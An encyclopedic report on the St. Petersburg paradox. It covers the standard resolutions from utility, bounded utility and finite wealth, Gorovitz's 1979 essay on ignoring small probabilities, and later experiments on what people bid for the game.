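# Samuel Gorovitz's "The St. Petersburg Puzzle" and the standard resolutions of the paradox

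## The game and the answers from utility and finite wealth, 1713 to 1977

"The St. Petersburg Puzzle" is a twelve-page essay by the philosopher Samuel Gorovitz, published in *Expected Utility Hypotheses and the Allais Paradox* (1979), a volume on rational choice theory edited by Maurice Allais and Ole Hagen. It is about the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing gamble has an infinite expected payout, although hardly anyone would pay much to play.

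### The game

A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins $2^n. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss and $4 for tails and then heads, and it doubles with each further tail. The question is how much one turn is worth.

The oldest answer is the game's expected value, the sum of each possible prize multiplied by its probability.

| Toss of first heads | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Chance of winning this much or less |
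|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $1 | 31/32 |
| 6 | 1/64 | $64 | $1 | 63/64 |
| 7 | 1/128 | $128 | $1 | 127/128 |

Every row adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The rows never end, so the sum eventually passes any finite number. Someone who ranks gambles by expected value should therefore give up any sum, even their life savings, for a single turn. But the chance of winning $4 or less is 3 in 4, and a player who paid $25 would come out ahead only one time in 16. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that "few of us would pay even $25", and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats this judgment as widely shared.

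The paradox is a rule with a consequence that looks absurd, not strictly a contradiction. It looks worse because every prize is finite, so the player is certain to win less than the game was supposedly worth before the first toss. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the decision theorist James Joyce, who found this absurd for people who value a wager only as a means to its winnings.

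The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem on 9 September 1713 in a letter to a French colleague, Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Richard Pulskamp has translated the letters as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In Nicolaus's version, the player throws a die until it shows a six and wins 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, depending on the number of throws. Montmort saw no difficulty in the problem, so Nicolaus showed him that calculating the game's value, x, gives an absurd result. The player has a one-in-six chance of winning one coin on the first throw, and otherwise faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. Hence x = (1 + 10x)/6, and the only solution is minus a quarter of a coin, even though the player cannot lose anything. (The algebra fails because x is not finite.) Montmort promised a reply for years, blamed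 laziness for the delay, and died without sending one.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Ten years later Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the best-known treatment in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the paradox its name. All three men used prizes half as large as those in the table, so their valuations need doubling for comparison with modern figures.

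### Utility in place of money

Cramer thought that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. Daniel Bernoulli independently arrived at much the same idea and built a theory on it. In his paper, which Louise Sommer translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), he imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both are right, expected value in money cannot be the measure for everybody. Bernoulli's theory instead uses expected utility, which is the sum of how much each outcome is worth to the person choosing, multiplied by that outcome's probability.

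Bernoulli also proposed a specific utility function. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so one extra ducat adds as much utility for someone with 1,000 ducats as ten do for someone with 10,000. This makes utility the logarithm of wealth, an example of what economists call diminishing marginal utility. The same function applies to bets other than the St. Petersburg game. Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even chance. The bet is fair in money, but under logarithmic utility, an even chance of ending with 50 or 150 ducats is worth the same as having √(50 × 150), or just under 87, for certain. For each player, accepting the bet is therefore equivalent to losing about 13 ducats.

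Now apply the logarithm to the game, for a player with no other wealth. The utility of $2^n is log(2^n), or n times log 2. Expected utility is therefore

log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ...).

The sum in brackets is 2, because it can be split into 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1, then 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1/2, then 1/8 + ..., which is 1/4, and so on, and these totals add up to 2. So the expected utility is 2 log 2, or log 4, and the game is worth as much to this player as $4 in hand. According to Neugebauer's literature survey, *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Bernoulli's own figure was 2 ducats, for prizes half as large. Richer players value the game more highly, because a given prize is smaller relative to their wealth and the utility curve flattens less over it. Bernoulli's figures, converted to the prizes used here, make the game worth about $6 to someone with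 $20 and about $12 to someone with $2,000.

Cramer had tried the square root instead of the logarithm, and ignored the player's existing wealth. That gives an expected utility of about 2.41, which is the utility of $5.83. Both functions increase without limit, but slowly enough that the game's expected utility is finite.

Nicolaus told his cousin in 1732 that the theory was ingenious but "does not solve the knot of the problem". He wanted to find the price that one party fairly owes the other, and he thought the buyer's pleasure from money was irrelevant to it. He preferred to explain the low price by people's neglect of very small probabilities.

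### Menger's stronger game

The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger raised a different objection, which did more lasting damage to Bernoulli's answer. He argued that Bernoulli's utility curve resolves the game only because the prizes grow too slowly to make the expected utility infinite. Menger had essentially finished his essay by 1923, presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927 and published it in 1934. It is available in English as *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979).

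Suppose, as Bernoulli did, that utility is the logarithm of the prize, taken here to base 10 for convenience. If the game pays $100 for heads on the first toss, $10,000 on the second, $100 million on the third, and in general $10^(2^n) on the nth, the utilities of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each outcome again adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. If utility is the square root of the prize, as Cramer proposed, prizes of $4^n are enough to make expected utility infinite.

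The construction works for any utility function without an upper limit:

1. If utility has no upper limit, then for every n there is some prize whose utility is at least 2^n.
2. Pick such a prize for each n and award it when the first heads comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2^n.
3. Each outcome then contributes at least 1 to expected utility, and the sum diverges.

How quickly the curve flattens makes no difference, provided that it has no ceiling. The physicist Ole Peters disputes this in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), arguing that Menger's paper contains mathematical errors and that logarithmic utility survives the modified games. Varma replied in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2013) that the alleged error is not there. The three steps above are elementary and don't depend on the details of Menger's text. The only thing they assume about the utility function is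 that it has no upper limit.

### A ceiling on utility

The natural response to Menger's game is to adopt bounded utility, the view that there is a finite limit that no outcome's utility exceeds. The game then cannot be set up, because the prizes it requires do not exist.

Cramer had already proposed the simplest version in his letter of 1728. He suggested that beyond some fortune, more money would give him no more pleasure and no more reason to play, and he set that point at 2^24, or 16,777,216, coins. With the prizes in the table and a ceiling at the same number of dollars, the first 24 outcomes contribute $1 each. The player reaches a later toss with probability 1/2^24 and then gets a prize valued at $2^24, which adds one more dollar, so the game is worth $25. (Cramer's own answer was 13 coins, or $26 if one doubles his ceiling along with his prizes.) The $25 is very close to Hacking's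 figure, but there is no reason in the argument to set the ceiling at 17 million.

The ceiling also seems inconsistent with experience. Few people would be indifferent between $17 million and $34 million, and Cramer himself admitted that 100 million gives more pleasure than 10 million. Neugebauer adds that anyone who had run out of uses for money could still pass it on to children and grandchildren. In the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, someone who would get no pleasure from another spoonful of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart.

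This objection is strong against Cramer's flat ceiling but weaker against bounded utility in general. A utility curve can rise forever and still stay below a limit, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 stays below 1, so every extra dollar is worth something. The more serious problem is how bounded utility treats small risks. Suppose losing everything has utility 0, the ceiling is 1, and a person's present fortune already has utility 0.999. That person must refuse any gamble with more than one chance in a thousand of losing everything, whatever the prize. Some will find this sensible when the prizes are money, but it is harder to accept when they are lives.

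Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, regards the many proposed solutions as disguised attempts to supply a still-missing behavioral justification for bounded utility. The economist Kenneth Arrow was content to adopt the bound because avoiding the paradox required it. There is also an argument for the bound from the axioms of expected utility theory, but a short version in circulation leaves out an essential step.

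The axiom in question is continuity. Suppose a person prefers C to B and B to A. Under the axiom, there is some chance of C, with A otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good as B for certain. Now let A be $1, B be $2, and C be a prize of infinite utility. Any chance of C above zero makes the gamble better than $2, and a zero chance leaves only the $1, so no chance of C makes the gamble exactly as good as $2. A person who satisfies the axiom therefore cannot assign infinite utility to any prize.

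The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry moves from here to the conclusion that utility must be bounded, on the ground that no "object (lottery or outcome)" can have infinite value. If one thinks only of outcomes, this does not follow. Let the utility of each sum of money simply be the number of dollars. Every sum then has finite utility, and there is no ceiling. Nor does continuity fail for gambles with finitely many outcomes, since each of these has a finite expected utility and one can always solve for the chance that balances A and C against B. The word "lottery" carries the argument, and spelled out it goes like this:

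1. Suppose utility has no ceiling. Menger's construction then yields a St. Petersburg gamble whose prizes all have finite utility and whose expected utility is infinite.
2. Suppose also that the person has preferences over gambles with infinitely many outcomes, this one among them.
3. The gamble is at least as good as a version that someone calls off, with no prize, if heads has not come by toss N. The shortened version has an expected utility of at least N.
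4. Now apply continuity with $1 as A, $2 as B and the St. Petersburg gamble as C. Let the chance of C be one in a million. Even if the gamble stops after two million tosses it is worth at least 2 million, and a millionth of that is 2, on top of nearly 1 from the dollar. The mixture beats $2. For a smaller chance, stop the gamble later. For a chance of zero, the person has only $1. No chance makes the mixture equal to $2, and continuity fails.

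So bounded utility follows from continuity together with a rich enough supply of gambles. The axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage guarantee that supply. According to a forum post titled *Utility need not be bounded*, Savage did not know at first that the axioms implied a bound, but Peter Fishburn proved it and Savage added the result to the second edition of the book. Under the axioms of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, by contrast, a person can rank only the gambles that the world contains. None of these is a St. Petersburg gamble, and utilities can be unbounded while every prospect has a finite value.

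The same post describes a repair of Savage's system that starts from gambles with finitely many outcomes and adds others as limits. The repair allows unbounded utility, but it assigns infinite utility to both the St. Petersburg game and the Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan devised and which pays a dollar more in every outcome. It therefore gives no reason to prefer Petrograd, although Petrograd is plainly the better game. Anyone with independent grounds for thinking that some good has no upper limit may still prefer to accept this result and restrict continuity. The continuity axiom was attractive because of ordinary gambles, and applying it to those does not require utility to be bounded.

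### A finite bank

The finite-bank resolution relies on the limits of the bank's wealth rather than on utility. Nobody can pay unlimited prizes, so the game actually offered has a finite expected value. The French mathematicians Alexis Fontaine, Buffon, Condorcet and Poisson all took up versions of this idea between the 1760s and the 1830s.

Suppose the bank holds $2^N and hands over everything it has if the player wins more than that. The first N outcomes contribute $1 each to the expected value. The chance of going beyond toss N is 1/2^N, and the player then collects $2^N, which adds another dollar and brings the total to N + 1 dollars. If the bank has about a million dollars (N = 20), the game is worth $21. If it has about $1.1 trillion (N = 40), the game is worth $41, and each doubling of the bank's wealth adds only one dollar. Joseph Bertrand suggested in 1889 that the prizes might be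 something more plentiful than coins, such as hydrogen atoms. Even with all of the some 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, the expected prize would be fewer than 270 atoms.

The finite-wealth answer is the most striking arithmetically, because it reduces the game's infinite expected value to a few dozen dollars without any theory of what money is worth. It is less convincing as an explanation of why people refuse to pay. A player who paid $41 to a bank with $1.1 trillion would lose money 31 times in 32, and John Maynard Keynes doubted that any sane person would accept such terms even from an honest bank.

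Jeffrey argued in *The Logic of Decision* that anyone who offers the game must be lying, because nobody has the unlimited funds needed to cover every prize. He added that even if a government printed the winnings, a "billion billion dollar bill" would cause enough inflation to make the expected utility finite.

The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two replies to Jeffrey. People sincerely make bets that they cannot cover, so the offer need not be a lie. More importantly, the question was what the St. Petersburg game is worth, and a game with capped prizes is a different game. If a theory of rational choice gives an absurd answer in some case, pointing out that the case will never arise does not defend the theory. Robert Aumann observed in 1977 that the prizes need not be money. They might be experiences, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research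 with spectacular results, which are not limited by the size of the bank or by inflation. If the worry is that the tossing might outlast the player, a single dart thrown at a line can settle the game at once, paying $2 if it lands in the first half, $4 if it lands in the next quarter, and so on. Jeffrey could still object that no real agent could deliver goods of unlimited value, whether in money or in anything else.

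Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson (2012) answer even this objection, in an argument reported in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If the offer is almost certainly bogus, a careful person will still give it some chance, perhaps one in a billion, of being genuine. Any positive chance of infinite expected utility itself has infinite expected utility, so the finite value of the capped game does not affect the result. The same problem arises for other choices. If two dinners each carry some minute chance of leading to a St. Petersburg game, both have infinite expected utility, and the theory can no longer rank them.

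A defender of the finite bank must therefore say that the chance of a genuine offer is exactly zero. *Utility need not be bounded* takes roughly this position and places such offers outside the scope of the theory, but a commenter on the post insists that people do give them some credence and need a theory for the beliefs they have. If utility is bounded, the dispute matters little, because a one-in-a-billion chance of even the best outcome is worth very little. Otherwise, finite wealth resolves the paradox only for someone who is certain that the bank's wealth is finite, or who has some justification for treating a one-in-a-billion chance as zero.

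## Gorovitz's essay of 1979 and the proposal to ignore small probabilities

The St. Petersburg paradox is easy to resolve if a person may treat very small probabilities as zero. Removing every outcome that is too unlikely to matter leaves only a few modest prizes. For this game, Gorovitz used a neglect threshold, a probability at or below which a person treats a possibility as if it could not happen.

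The essay fills pages 259 to 270 of *Expected Utility Hypotheses and the Allais Paradox*, a volume about the dispute between Allais, a French economist, and what he called the "American School". Since the early 1950s he had been attacking the school's theory, founded by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that a rational person maximizes expected utility. The volume contains his long criticism of the school's axioms, essays on both sides, and his rejoinder.

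Allais's best-known counterexample consists of two choices. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. In the first choice, people reject the gamble because of a 1 percent chance of nothing, which makes the example awkward for anyone who wants to ignore chances of about that size.

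Gorovitz apparently wanted to ignore small probabilities. The evidence is a single sentence by Neugebauer, who writes that Gorovitz took a probability of 1/128 to be negligible in the St. Petersburg game "without further justification or reference". Neugebauer does not report what Gorovitz said in the essay about infinite expected values, bounded utility or finite banks, or whether treating 1/128 as negligible was his main answer or a passing remark.

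The cutoff gives a sensible price for the game. The probability that heads first comes on toss seven is 1/128, which is below the cutoff, so only the first six prizes count. Each adds $1 to the expected value, so the game is worth $6. A player who pays $6 has a one in four chance of making a profit.

The six outcomes have a combined probability of 63/64, and the threshold does not determine how to treat the other 1/64. If it pays nothing, the game is worth $6. If one assumes that the game must end within six tosses and scales up the six probabilities so that they sum to 1, the game is worth $6 × 64/63, or about $6.10. If a longer run of tails pays the largest remaining prize, $64, the game is worth $7. The difference is trivial here, but it grows with the prizes.

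### Moral impossibility

The idea of ignoring small chances is nearly as old as the game. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it to Montmort in February 1714, in the same letter where he reported the absurd value of minus a quarter of a coin. He concluded that the usual rule for valuing a gamble is not always right. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. By the same reasoning, he thought a lottery ticket is worth less than its share of the prize money when there are one or two large prizes and a great many tickets.

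Nicolaus called such cases "morally impossible", a term he took from his uncle James Bernoulli, whose book on probability had appeared the year before. James counted something as morally certain if its probability was so close to 1 that nobody would notice the difference. Neugebauer recounts that James wanted magistrates to set the threshold, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1,000, so that every judge would apply the same standard.

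In his letter of 1728, Cramer argued that people will pay only a low price because further millions would be of little use to them. Nicolaus replied that ordinary people don't consider the millions at all. They refuse to pay 20 coins ($40 with the prizes used here) because they would almost certainly lose money, and a slight chance of a great sum does not make up for that. This is a fair objection to Cramer's ceiling, which leaves a prize of $64 or $128 at its full value.

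Nicolaus then tried to calculate a price. Suppose a sensible person will not pay 20 coins because he regards winning more than 20 as impossible. The next prize above 20 is 32 coins, which has a probability of 1/64. Without that prize and the larger ones, the game is worth 2½ coins, or $5. But Nicolaus also reasoned that the excluded prizes have a combined probability of 1/32, so a person who ignores them all should also ignore any single outcome with that probability. This removes one more prize and lowers the value to $4. He did not know which argument was better, though by 1732 he had settled on 2½ coins.

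Both calculations infer a threshold from the refusal to pay, then use that threshold to justify a low price. Nicolaus admitted that he had no independent way to fix the number, since there is hardly more reason to count a chance of 1/100 as nothing than a chance of 1/99. Cramer objected that he could find out how much money would be enough for him by consulting his own wishes, but could never find the point at which a probability becomes zero. In his last surviving letter on the game, Nicolaus suggested combining his threshold with the two utility theories, but he did not work out how.

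### D'Alembert's lottery

Gorovitz's figure of 1/128 had already appeared in a work by the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert, *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1761). D'Alembert imagined a St. Petersburg game limited to 100 tosses, which has an expected value of $100. A player who paid that much would need heads to stay away until the seventh toss to recover the stake. He put the odds against this at 127 to 1 and thought that nobody should risk even a moderate sum on such a chance, however immense the gain. (These are the odds against heads first arriving on exactly the seventh toss. Any later toss would also recover the stake, so the correct odds are 63 to 1.)

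As proof, he offered a lottery with 128 tickets and one prize of 10 million. The expected value of a ticket is 78,125, and he asked who would be insane enough to pay that much. Daniel Bernoulli's theory explains refusing to pay just as well, because 78,125 is a fortune to most people. D'Alembert saw this difficulty and reduced the prize to 128 écus, which makes the expected value of a ticket one écu. He maintained that anyone who bought a ticket would still regard the écu as lost.

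His argument depends on this smaller lottery, but the example is not convincing, because people buy lottery tickets at far worse odds. Neugebauer mentions that the French lottery withdrew a prize with odds of one in 44 million because people bet on it too seldom, which suggests that some did bet on it. The smaller lottery also raises a problem for the threshold. If each ticket's chance of winning is negligible, each ticket is worth nothing, yet someone who buys all 128 is certain to win 128 écus.

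D'Alembert himself raised the difficulty of how to treat a probability of 1/999 if 1/1,000 counts as zero. It would be strange for the value of a chance to drop to nothing in one step. With a threshold of 1/128, for example, a 1/127 chance of $1 million is worth $7,874, but a 1/128 chance is worth nothing. One could instead shrink 1/999 a little and 1/998 a little less, but that requires a law for the shrinking and a reason to stop before reaching 1/4 or 1/3. D'Alembert took these questions to show that the ordinary theory of probability was imperfect. They are at least as serious a problem for his own rule, since the ordinary theory has no threshold to explain.

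### Buffon and the fear of death

Nicolaus had no threshold with a basis outside the game, and the naturalist Buffon tried to supply one. His essay of 1777 is available in English in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon reasoned that people fear nothing more than death, so a chance of death that doesn't worry them is too small to matter in anything else. According to his mortality tables, the odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours, and men of that age do not worry about dying within a day. Buffon concluded that any probability of 1/10,000 or less should count as zero. If a man bought a ticket every day in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one prize, Buffon would offer him an even bet that he would die before he won.

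Daniel Bernoulli approved of Buffon's method but thought his threshold was too high. He wrote to Buffon in 1762 that the men who feel no fear are healthy, while the mortality tables include people who are already ill, so 1/100,000 would be more accurate. For money, Buffon used a higher threshold of 1/1,000 because he thought other hopes and fears were much weaker than the fear of death. He therefore dismissed the St. Petersburg prizes with probabilities below 1/1,024.

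The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), agreed that people disregard the risk of dying within the day, but denied that they have good reason to: "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether anyone would be perfectly at ease if their name were on one of 10,000 tickets in a public lottery to choose an immediate victim. The probability is the same as in Buffon's example, and only the attention people pay to it differs. If Gibbon is right, people ignore the risk in Buffon's tables because they don't think about it, so their behavior doesn't show which probabilities they should ignore.

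Buffon's own text contains a similar counterexample. A man whose friend has entrusted him with a large sum will write a note about it that same day, in case he dies. Buffon answered that the man does this out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, without fearing death himself. But the owner would not need a note for his peace of mind if a 1/10,000 chance of death counted for nothing.

*On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old actuarial treatise, notes that Condorcet used another method and got a very different number from Buffon's. It calls the fraction arbitrary and suggests that each man might usefully find out what risk his own temperament lets him ignore.

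### The price under each threshold

In the original game, the choice of threshold has little effect on the value. Each time the threshold halves, one more outcome counts and the value rises by $1. The table includes two limits from the mathematician Émile Borel, who regarded events less probable than these as impossible on a human or a cosmic scale.

| Proposed by | Probabilities ignored | Last toss that counts | Value of the game |
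|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1/64 and below | 5 | $5 |
| D'Alembert, Gorovitz | 1/128 and below | 6 | $6 |
| Buffon, for money | below 1/1,024 | 10 | $10 |
| Buffon, in general | 1/10,000 and below | 13 | $13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1/100,000 and below | 16 | $16 |
| Borel, human scale | below one in a million | 19 | $19 |
| (for comparison) | one in a trillion and below | 39 | $39 |
| Borel, cosmic scale | below 1 in 10^50 | 166 | $166 |

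Buffon told Daniel Bernoulli that the difference between their numbers hardly affected his conclusions. He was right for this game, since the difference changes its value by $3.

But these values are low because the prizes only double. Suppose the game pays $1,000 for heads on the first toss, $1 million on the second, and in general $1,000^n on the nth. With Gorovitz's threshold, six outcomes remain, and the nth contributes $500^n, for a total of about $16 quadrillion. A player who paid that would lose money 31 times in 32. The threshold guarantees a finite value, but the advice is no more sensible than before.

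The exact threshold now matters a great deal. Ignoring 1/64 as well, as Nicolaus did, cuts the value to about $31 trillion, one five-hundredth as much. The six-dollar calculation also left open what longer runs should pay. That choice now matters too, because letting them pay the top remaining prize doubles the value instead of adding a dollar.

Ignoring small probabilities is therefore not enough on its own, so Nicolaus's suggestion of combining it with utility has some merit. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm makes the $1,000^n game worth $1 million to a player with no other wealth, even when every outcome counts. Menger's game, with prizes of $10^(2^n), still has infinite expected utility under the logarithm. If only the first six outcomes count, however, each adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total of 6 is the utility of $1 million. The expected value of those six outcomes in plain dollars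 is about $1.6 × 10^62. A threshold keeps the sum finite whatever the prizes are, and a flattening utility curve keeps it from being enormous in these two games.

### Allais on repeated play and ruin

All these values are for a single game. D'Alembert overlooked how much repetition raises the chance of seeing a rare event. He imagined 2^100 players who each toss a coin 100 times, and he was sure that none of them would get 100 heads or 100 tails in a row. He thought anyone could safely bet on this. On average, two players would get such a run, and the chance that nobody does is only about 14 percent, so he would probably have lost the bet.

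Allais made the distinction between playing once and playing many times central to his treatment of the game in the 1979 volume. Neugebauer reports that Allais accepted that the diminishing value of money and the neglect of small chances may both affect what a person pays for a single game. But over many games, rare events become practically certain. The chance of at least one game in which heads first comes on toss seven is 63 percent in 128 games and over 99.9 percent in 1,000. Allais therefore thought expected value could be the rational guide for repeated play, particularly for a company that wants to maximize its profits.

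Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the average prize, converted to the version used here, was $9.82. The results that Hey and colleagues reproduce imply that heads took seven tosses or more in only 39 games, which supplied 41 percent of the winnings. A bank that set its price by Gorovitz's threshold would have charged $6 and lost almost $4 a game.

The game's true value is not $9.82 either, because the average tends to rise with the number of games. The mathematician William Feller proved in 1945 that the fair price for each of n games grows as the logarithm of n to base 2. With the prizes used here, it is about $10 for 1,024 games and $20 for roughly a million. Ignoring every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,024 or 1 in 2^20 gives the same prices for a single game. One might therefore defend a threshold as a rough measure of how often a person expects to face similar gambles.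 Feller's result can't show that ignoring small chances is right when there will be no second play, however, because it concerns long runs and his formula gives a price of zero for one game.

Allais also thought it mattered when the players settle their debts. If the price is fixed at $20 a game, the players settle only at the end, and the number of games has no limit, the average prize eventually passes $20 and the bank is almost certainly ruined. If they settle after each game, the player is in more danger. Fifteen games in sixteen pay less than $20, and a player who starts with $1,000 will probably run out of money long before the million or so games it takes for the average prize to reach $20.

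A player can avoid this by staking a constant fraction of their wealth instead of a constant sum, as William Whitworth proposed in 1886. Each game then multiplies the player's wealth by some factor, and long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of that factor. This gives Daniel Bernoulli's formula without assuming anything about the pleasure money gives, though the argument again depends on playing many times.

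Allais had a simpler rule for gambles that a person will face only once. Prudent people first decide the largest loss they are prepared to bear. He also saw nothing irrational in preferring a nearly certain fortune to a tiny chance of a much larger one, even when the latter has a higher expected value. This explains well why nobody would stake their life savings on one turn of the St. Petersburg game, but not why someone who could easily afford to lose $25 would still refuse to pay that much to play.

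## Tests and defences of the threshold, 1980 to 2026

Nicolaus Bernoulli and his successors relied on their own sense of what a reasonable person would pay for the St. Petersburg game. Since the 1980s, experimenters have asked people to bid on it. In most of these experiments, the median bid comes to $3 or $4 with the prizes used here, far below Hacking's $25.

### What people bid

Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, collected sealed hypothetical bids from students and from professionals in statistics, economics and management science. The bids covered four games: the original with prizes of $2^n, two with $5 or $10 added to every prize, and one with every prize doubled. The bids fitted a rule that Michel Treisman proposed in 1983, under which a person bids the prize for heads on the second toss because the game lasts two tosses on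 average. This gives $4 for the original game and $9, $14 and $8 for the others. Ignoring probabilities of 1/128 and below gives about $6, $11, $16 and $12, which is a worse fit. But when the same people ranked the games, many of the experts departed from Treisman's rule.

Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2009), in *On the empirical relevance of St. Petersburg lotteries*, offered 30 subjects nine games, capped at one to nine tosses and each priced 25 cents below its expected value. The subjects staked their own money, and the experimenters picked one game at random to play for real. Most subjects were unwilling to play, and the experimenters concluded that most were risk-averse. A threshold of 1/128 could explain why someone refused a game capped at seven or more tosses, but not a shorter one, because every outcome of a shorter game is more probable than that.

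Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, gave 20 university students $5 or $10 one week before taking their bids for a real game, so that the students would think of the money as their own. The prizes started at $1 and were half as large as those in this report. The median bid was $1.75, compared with $1.50 among 220 people who bid on a hypothetical game. Bids changed in proportion when the experimenters changed the smallest prize, so it is reasonable to double these medians to $3.50 and $3 to match this report's prizes. For those prizes, Gorovitz's threshold gives $6, and the economist Colin Camerer's explanation, which combines a dislike of losses with a bank limited to $1 billion, gives $17.55.

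Limiting the number of tosses made little difference to the bids. The expected value rose from $2.50 for a game of at most three tosses to $8.50 for one of at most 15, but the typical bid was $1.50 or $2 for every length. The rarest outcome of the three-toss game has a probability of 1/8. If people bid no more for longer games because they neglect small probabilities, they must be ignoring chances far greater than 1/128.

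Hayden and Platt think people instead bid the median prize, the middle one when all possible results are lined up in order. In their game it lies between $1 and $2, however long the game can last. They also found that people bid more per game when offered 10, 100 or 1,000 games at once, and argued, mistakenly, that diminishing utility would have the opposite effect. For a player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth, one game is worth $4 but two together are worth about $9.63, because a good result in one can make up for a bad result in the other.

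Neugebauer tried to find the threshold itself. In Hannover, 137 economics students bid their own money in an auction in which the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Three versions of the gamble had a top prize of €250, €1,000 or €10,000, and a fourth had no limit. The smallest prize was again €1. Median bids lay between €1.50 and €2.01, with no statistically significant differences. This is limited evidence of neglect, because each comparison had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a small difference. Neugebauer raised this figure to 68 percent by combining three comparisons as if they were independent, but all three involve the same group of 47 students.

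He then surveyed 361 people on campus about games with top prizes from €10 to €1,000. The median offer rose from €1 to €2 to €3 as the top prize went from €10 to €16 to €32, and it stayed at €3 for the longer games. Neugebauer's paper is inconsistent about the cutoff, mentioning both 1/64 and 1/16, but the results fit 1/64 better. People offered more for the €32 game than for the €16 game, so they apparently took account of a 1/32 chance, but prizes with a chance of 1/64 or less did not raise the median offer. The 1/64 cutoff is Nicolaus Bernoulli's threshold rather than Gorovitz's, although the two imply values only 50 cents apart in these games, too close for the tests to separate them reliably. The stated offers were also inflated. Of the 99 people who said they would pay €5 or more, only 19 bought the game when offered it for €5.

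Finally, about 230 students in Granada bid in auctions for five versions of the game. The table compares their bids with the values that four methods give the same games. The last column uses a weighting discussed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which squares the chance of winning at least a given amount. This makes small chances matter less without reducing any of them to zero.

| Top prize | Median bid | Average bid | Expected value | Ignoring 1/128 and below | Logarithmic utility, no other wealth | Squared chances |
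|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €16 | €1.10 | €1.44 | €3.00 | €3.00 | €1.92 | €1.47 |
| €32 | €1.58 | €2.06 | €3.50 | €3.50 | €1.96 | €1.48 |
| €64 | €1.50 | €2.09 | €4.00 | €4.00 | €1.98 | €1.49 |
| €128 | €1.94 | €2.16 | €4.50 | €3.00 | €1.99 | €1.50 |
| €1,024 | €2.00 | €2.12 | €6.00 | €3.00 | €2.00 | €1.50 |

The €16 game has no outcome less likely than 1/16, yet the students bid less than half its expected value, which neglect of small chances cannot explain. Logarithmic utility and Buchak's weighting both give prices that are close to the bids and nearly the same for every length of game, so bids that barely change with length do not show that people treat any probability as zero. Because logarithmic utility has no bound, it also avoids Neugebauer's objection that bounded utility would make €32 as pleasant as unlimited wealth.

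Logarithmic utility also has problems. It gives higher prices for people who take their savings into account, and it may be the wrong kind of explanation. Hayden and Platt cite an experiment by Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt in which minutes of waiting replaced the money. People tend to gamble on delays rather than accept a fixed one, so diminishing utility should not have held the participants back, but they still chose low values.

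Even clear evidence that people neglect small chances would not show that doing so is rational, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against Buffon. Neugebauer himself suspects that neglecting small chances has made great disasters more likely. He concludes that it is prudent to insure against unlikely catastrophes and rational not to stake anything significant on unlikely gains. A threshold alone cannot justify both policies, because a chance that counts as zero is not worth insuring against.

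### Smith's tolerance and Monton's fifty tails

The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rational people need not take account of outcomes with arbitrarily low probability. His defence does not rely on how people actually behave. He holds that for each gamble in each decision, there is some probability above zero below which a person may ignore an outcome. This threshold can vary, and might be 1/128 in one case and one in a trillion in another.

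His argument begins with the rule that one should ignore outcomes whose probability is zero, which few would dispute. No one can be required to follow a rule about an exact quantity with infinite precision, so the rule must allow some tolerance. A person who ignores outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero has therefore followed it well enough.

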